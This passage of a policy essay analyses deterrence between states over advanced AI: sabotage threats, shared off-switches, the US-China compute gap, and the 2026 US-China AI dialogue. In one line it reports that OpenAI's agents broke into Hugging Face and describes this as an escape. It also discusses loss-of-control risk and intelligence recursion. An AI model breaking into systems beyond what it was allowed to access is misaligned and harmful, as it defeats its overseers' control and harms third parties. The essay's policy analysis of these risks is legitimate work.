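Shared control takes time, and a guilty state will try to delay the decision. It can dispute the evidence, ask for another test or question the inspectors' motives. A rival that feared the state's AI was rapidly improving itself might abandon the process and attack. The off-switch therefore calms a crisis only if its holders can act before any rival decides to attack. Pausing the AI automatically and debating the evidence afterwards would work better than voting first.

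*Against racing to AGI* describes how a crisis could go wrong without such a mechanism. One state begins to hide its most advanced work, and another, with no milder option left, considers firing missiles at a data centre that it wrongly believes is training the most powerful AI so far. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests avoiding large jumps in severity between successive rungs of the escalation ladder. It also recommends emergency communication channels and clear ways to de-escalate.

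### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military came close to acting on a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report.

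Officials looked at the underlying evidence and called off the operation when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship.

CNN relied on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One of the four said the episode had "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary for The Intercept, and says it could have led to human extinction. That is possible but far from what happened, since boarding a cargo ship would have left both governments many chances to avoid a nuclear war.

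The incident is relevant to MAIM no matter how close war was. Officials suspected China of helping with a forbidden weapons programme, and the evidence was an AI's interpretation of secret data. The familiar format made a chatbot's error look like ordinary intelligence work. A second look caught the error only just before the operation. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the American military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-produced information.

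An intelligence service looking for hidden data centres would have even more reason to use AI, because it would have to search huge numbers of satellite images, power records and intercepted messages. If two agencies relied on the same chatbot, they would have the common weakness in the table, so their agreement would prove little. States could require the second check to start from the raw evidence, use different people and software, and be completed before any aircraft took off.

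### When one side is ahead

The calculations so far treat the two states as equals, which the United States and China are not. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres for Epoch AI that November. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has large cooling units that are visible from space, and they used the number and size of these units to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips it had probably installed.

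Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100 equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth. Two other Chinese sites might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

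This compares only two buildings. The gap between the countries is wider in chip production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance, for roughly 1/25 of the total compute. China also has foreign chips, so Huawei's output understates the compute China can use. The gap in finished models is much smaller, but *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that it may grow to as much as nine months.

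Restraint is less attractive to a state that has a lead. Suppose a race has a 0.25 probability of ending in disaster for everyone, an outcome worth −100 to each state. Otherwise one state wins, which is worth 100 to it and −100 to the other. Mutual restraint is worth 20 to each.

| Leader's chance of winning if there is no disaster | What restraint adds for the leader | What restraint adds for the laggard | Chance of disaster above which the leader prefers restraint |
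|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | Any |
| 70% | 15 | 75 | 14% |
| 80% | 0 | 90 | 25% |
| 90% | −15 | 105 | 33% |

Evenly matched states gain equally from restraint. But a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning gains nothing from it, while the laggard gains 90 units of payoff. Whether the leader stays in the regime therefore depends heavily on how likely it thinks a disaster is, and its own experts disagree. The threat of sabotage can help keep the leader in. If it cut the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 70 percent, restraint would be worth 15 units more to the leader than racing.

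*Against racing to AGI* uses a different model and is more hopeful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing is so dangerous, even for the winner, that the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs are 5 each for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. People who favour racing tend to imagine a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

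If a state expects its rival to hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 5q and racing is worth 1 + 2q. Restraint is better once q passes one third, so even moderate trust would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that readers should consider only the order of the payoffs. But they give both states the same payoffs, which hides the problem that arises when one state is ahead. A government confident enough of its lead might value racing alone at 6 instead of 3, which would put it back in the prisoner's dilemma.

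The compute gap also makes it hard to write rules that look fair to both sides. If both countries capped every site at Horinger's present capacity, the owner of Colossus 2 would have to shut down about 93 percent of it, while Huawei would shut down nothing. If each site gave up half its capacity, Colossus 2 would still have 14 times the capacity of Horinger, and China would have formally accepted that gap. A compromise might start with unequal caps that converged over several years. In return for giving up its lead, the United States would want something it could not get by racing, such as inspections inside Chinese data centres.

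Sabotage also affects the two sides unequally, because the country with 14 times as much computing power in its largest site has more to lose in an exchange of attacks on data centres. The laggard may therefore be more willing to start one, and the leader would have to deter it by threatening something other than AI.

### How the regime would wear out

Even if both powers wanted to stay in the regime, it would become less effective over time. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's supply of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, the share of the world's chips that a dangerous project needs shrinks about tenfold a year. A project that needed 10 percent of the total today would need 1 percent next year and 0.01 percent in three years. If states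 stopped making new chips but algorithms kept improving, the project would need only 0.4 percent after three years.

*Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence will slow AI progress but not stop it permanently, because developers may eventually be able to build AI more capable than today's best systems without a giant data centre that rivals could watch or attack.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people often overstate how quickly technical change makes agreements obsolete. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will remain in flux for years. This is a good argument about military uses of AI, which the centre mainly has in mind. It is less reassuring about a recursion, which could happen inside a company's data centre before any army adopted the results.

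New chip makers would weaken a regime that relied on watching a few factories. This looks manageable for the next few years. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, largely because export controls deny China the machines for making the densest chips. They doubt China will have its own before then.

Huawei's chips would still matter because of their number. Somala and Bye estimate that the company will make 1.5 million in 2026, so inspectors who lost track of 1 percent would lose 15,000 chips. Outsiders have already had trouble counting them. American officials estimated at most about 200,000 for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate Cottier and Bye use of 907,000 sales of one model, the Ascend 910C, by the end of March 2026.

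Each additional country that could build dangerous AI would also make a violation more likely. If every such country had a 2 percent chance of a serious violation each year, two countries would have a 67 percent chance of going ten years without one, and six would have a 30 percent chance. Six countries would also form 15 pairs of rivals instead of one, and a concession that reassured one neighbour might alarm another. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted even to three nuclear peers.

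Governments are more tempted to withdraw when a secret project needs fewer chips and less time, and when they expect the regime to end soon. A regime with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year lasts 20 years on average, while one with a 20 percent chance lasts five. If leaving first were worth as much to a state as ten years of membership, it would stay in the first regime but leave the second. Doubts about the regime's future can therefore help end it, because governments that expect it to collapse will prepare to leave before their rivals do.

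States could try to restore the breakout time by returning to weaker AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that they might have to delete any systems that can automate AI research, because a state with such a system could break out quickly even with little compute. It acknowledges that verifying this looks difficult. An inspector who watches someone erase a file still can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

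### A standoff or a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In "Threat of Sabotage", which closely resembles MAIM, countries keep each other's AI weak by threatening to interfere. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually stop it. The other two are an American government project to dominate AI and a continuation of today's light regulation.

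| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse by malicious actors | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher judge the risk unacceptable in every scenario except the halt. They say Threat of Sabotage slows AI and requires little cooperation, but they are unsure it would be stable. It lasts only while rivals can see each other's projects and have the means and time to sabotage them, and all of these conditions could change. They add that even if the two countries settled their rivalry, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

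Two researchers who favour a halt assigned these ratings by judgement. Their "high" for war accounts for the possibility that a standoff will break down, but their "low" ratings for a halt are for one that works. They list the difficulty of achieving a working halt only as a separate drawback.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent under a working halt, 40 percent under a standoff and 60 percent if states attempt a halt and fail. Aiming for a halt would then be the better choice only if it had more than a 40 percent chance of working. Barnett and Scher admit that a global halt is not politically feasible now. They want states to build the off switch first, so that a halt is possible if governments change their minds.

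The two scenarios are also more alike than the table suggests. Barnett and Scher say that a sabotage standoff with good monitoring and longer breakout times would resemble a global off switch. A managed regime would have both features, so its risk of war should be lower than their "high" rating. The risk would still be higher than under a working halt as long as several projects stayed close to the frontier.

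*Against racing to AGI* makes a cautious case for a standoff as a way to buy time. Even a temporary pause in frontier AI development would give researchers longer to learn how to control AI and societies longer to adapt. Deterrence and cooperation could reinforce each other, because cooperation would make the extra years provided by deterrence more productive.

For example, if researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of solving the control problem, they have a 27 percent chance of solving it within three years and a 47 percent chance within six. If cooperation doubled the yearly chance, these figures would rise to 49 and 74 percent. But war is also more likely over a longer period. A 2 percent yearly risk adds up to about 11 percent over six years.

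Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that someone always fails to get the word, as a saying from nuclear history has it. They also worry that a standoff might encourage states to train AI systems to defeat a powerful enemy, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. It might also create so much hostility that states could no longer cooperate.

They can't say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and they leave open whether states should pursue deterrence at all. They are much more confident in recommending cooperation. Their caution about deterrence seems right for a standoff based on threats alone. Monitoring and a joint switch would reduce the danger of misjudgement, but AI would keep getting cheaper. States would still need to use the extra years to prepare something more durable.

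### Power over every AI project

A body that could stop any AI project in the world would have power over everyone who relied on AI. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium even under the halt they prefer. They still consider shared power to stop AI less dangerous than one country's power to build it alone.

The danger would be greatest if the body could stop every project except one. Whoever controlled the exempt project would have the monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent. This could happen openly, if states allowed a single joint project to continue, or through a secret exemption for a government that held some of the keys. Pooling the world's frontier compute would deliberately create such a project, so its members would need particularly strong protection against a takeover.

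Other abuses would be less dramatic. Two great powers could use inspections to slow companies from countries they disliked, or use the chip registry to keep poorer countries dependent on them. A government could turn its surveillance of AI researchers against political opponents. *Against racing to AGI* leaves to future research the question of whether MAIM would concentrate power in a way that helped a small group take over with AI.

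The risk of capture also grows the longer the institution lasts. If a government or faction had a 1 percent chance of capturing it each year, the total risk would be about 5 percent over five years and 26 percent over 30. A halt lasting decades would need better safeguards than a standoff that states expected to replace within a few years.

One safeguard is to separate the power to stop AI from the power to run it. A body that owned no large clusters and trained no models could still deny AI to others, but it would have no superintelligence to rule them with. If states allowed a joint project, they could leave it as exposed to sabotage as any other, so that members could disable it if someone seized control.

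States could also limit the harm from a deadlock among the keyholders. They could let stops on ordinary services expire automatically, but require a vote of approval before the largest training and research projects resume.

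## How far have the United States and China moved towards it?

The United States and China have begun to talk about the risks of AI but have done little else. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had announced no limits on AI development, no monitoring of each other's projects and no shared means of shutting one down.

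### The Washington summit

The two governments had held earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

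Talks devoted to AI resumed only after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Semafor reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to focus on keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". That aim would not restrain either government. The first session took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

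Xi then made a state visit to Washington. China's official summary, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), lists an "AI Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "communication channel for AI incidents". The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese summary uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments plan to discuss AI vastly better than humans.

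The lack of a definition of an incident matters more than the name. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the known victim was an American company, and nobody outside the two governments can tell whether a similar escape would oblige the United States to warn China.

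Trade officials have led the work so far. According to a May 2026 analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this is practical because the trade teams already meet often, but the dialogue will probably lean towards trade issues such as export controls. The two armed forces are handling crisis communication separately from the trade officials, and in September they agreed only to conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible". If an AI system attacked a power grid, officials might lose time working out whether to call the other country's finance officials or its armed forces.

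Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

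### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It says Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety, and for AI to remain under human control. "Minimum guardrails" therefore seems to describe a shared attitude rather than a particular rule.

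Bessent was more specific the next day, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work. Even a strict version of the agreement would limit how armed forces use AI but would not slow AI development. It also would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship earlier in the year, because people were involved at every stage of that operation.

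Neither government appears to have announced that the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted their conversations there as that round. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The table compares these steps with the parts of a managed regime.

| Part of the regime | Closest step by early December 2026 | What is still missing |
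|---|---|---|
| Communication | Agreement to create an incident channel | Published staffing, a list of reportable incidents and a duty to respond |
| Shared definitions | None published | Agreed meanings of "incident", "guardrails" and a dangerous project |
| Monitoring | Plan to exchange methods for testing models | Access to each other's models, chips or data centres |
| Limits | Human involvement in major military operations | Limits on training, compute or automated AI research |
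| Joint shutdown | None | An agreed procedure, shared keys and suitable hardware |

Exchanging testing methods is the most promising of these steps. Bessent described it in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both countries tested models the same way, they could later agree on limits based on the results. But Bessent spoke of testing models before release, and an intelligence recursion could run inside a company for months without anyone releasing a model.

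### Confidence-building without verification

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September agreement is not arms control. It doesn't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and it includes no means of verification or enforcement. She classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to make accidental escalation less likely by making rivals more transparent to each other and helping them communicate.

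The agreement could be useful by that standard. Lonergan notes that both governments worry about AI's effect on decisions about nuclear weapons, and that China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. A channel could help prevent such miscalculation even if both countries continued their AI race.

The earlier example of a false alarm gives an idea of how much it could help. A government that was 84 percent sure its rival was cheating preferred to attack, and would have waited if it had been less than 67 percent sure. Suppose it first uses the channel to ask for an explanation. An innocent rival manages to give a convincing one 80 percent of the time, and a guilty rival 40 percent of the time, by lying. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the rival is cheating is

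(0.84 × 0.4) / (0.84 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 0.8) = 0.72.

The government would still attack. If inspectors could check the explanation, so that only 5 percent of guilty rivals got away with lying, the estimated probability of guilt would fall to 25 percent and the government would wait. In a milder case, where the government was 75 percent sure of the rival's guilt, a call alone would be enough to prevent an attack, because the same unchecked explanation would lower that to 60 percent. So a channel without verification can prevent some attacks, but it helps least when suspicion is greatest.

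### What the Cold War hotline led to

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. Eight months later, in June 1963, the two countries agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during a war in the Middle East in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. A similar channel for AI could let one government reassure the other if, say, a company suddenly moved a large number of chips for a harmless reason.

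The hotline didn't slow the arms race, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold by the mid-1980s. It also didn't keep the two countries out of crises. In October 1973, during another war in the Middle East, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide.

Later agreements were more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. No such list has been published for the AI channel, and the United States and China could write one without revealing any models or giving up any chips.

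Some confidence-building measures eventually led to inspections. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks in advance, but they did not have to invite foreign observers. In Stockholm in 1986, the same countries lowered the threshold and accepted inspections that the host country could not refuse. A year later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to much more intrusive inspections in a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

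That is an encouraging precedent, but the step from voluntary notice to compulsory inspection took 11 years. It also required a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations, and it is hard to tell how much the earlier measures contributed. Governments may not have 11 years to take a similar step on AI, because some forecasters now expect it to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

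America's record with China is less encouraging. For hours after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, senior Chinese officials did not answer American diplomats' calls. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Both governments would need to agree to answer the AI channel even when relations are at their worst.

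### What each government wants

On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi called for safeguards and human control at the summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump accepted "minimum guardrails", but said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation. The Straits Times attributes his reluctance to wanting to preserve American leadership. That fits the earlier finding that a state with a large lead gains little from restraint unless it fears a disaster.

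Xi's position requires less sacrifice from China. China has far less compute, so it can call for coordination without giving up a lead, and "human control" is vague enough to fit almost any policy. Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule, which gives it a domestic reason to want control over the technology. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises this vagueness, saying that China has not published a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of it. It also warns that rivalry may overshadow the dialogue unless both governments act in line with their stated aims.

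China's published accounts of the two summits contain no red line for AI and no threat to disable an American project. This reveals little about what Chinese military planners intend, but neither leader has made the open threat that deterrence requires. The diplomacy of 2026 has therefore begun differently from how *Superintelligence Strategy* expected, with a warning channel between trade negotiators and no acknowledged standoff.

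Meanwhile, American chip policy was becoming more confrontational. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

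These restrictions may preserve the American lead, but they could make a later agreement harder to verify. A foreign data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company keeps records that American officials may be able to obtain. If the company switches to Huawei chips at home, the officials will know less about what it is doing. China would also have less reason to trust an American promise to share the benefits of AI. But Washington could offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections. Brookings lists how the restrictions relate to the dialogue among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

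The personal relationship between the leaders has kept the talks going despite these disputes. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their rapport helps to start negotiations, but a deterrence regime would have to survive both men leaving office.

### The end of New START

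Even an established verification system can fail when political relations collapse. New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries stopped inspecting each other in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine.

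Inspections stopped almost six years before the treaty ended, although missiles had not become harder to count, the inspectors knew their work, and the governments had decades of experience with it. An AI agreement would begin with less experience and cover things that are harder to count, so it would be at least as vulnerable to disputes over other issues.

China was never a party to New START and has long refused to join American and Russian negotiations on nuclear limits, arguing that their arsenals are far larger than its own. It might likewise refuse any cap on AI, or any inspectors, until it has caught up. Its nuclear record counts against the idea that China will welcome limits on AI because it is behind.

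Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons together in China on 19 November. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports agreements on energy and nuclear risks, but Ordoñez's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found that the trip produced little beyond a joint statement. If China later accepted inspections of its nuclear forces, that would be a much better sign for a verified AI agreement than anything the United States or China has yet said about AI.
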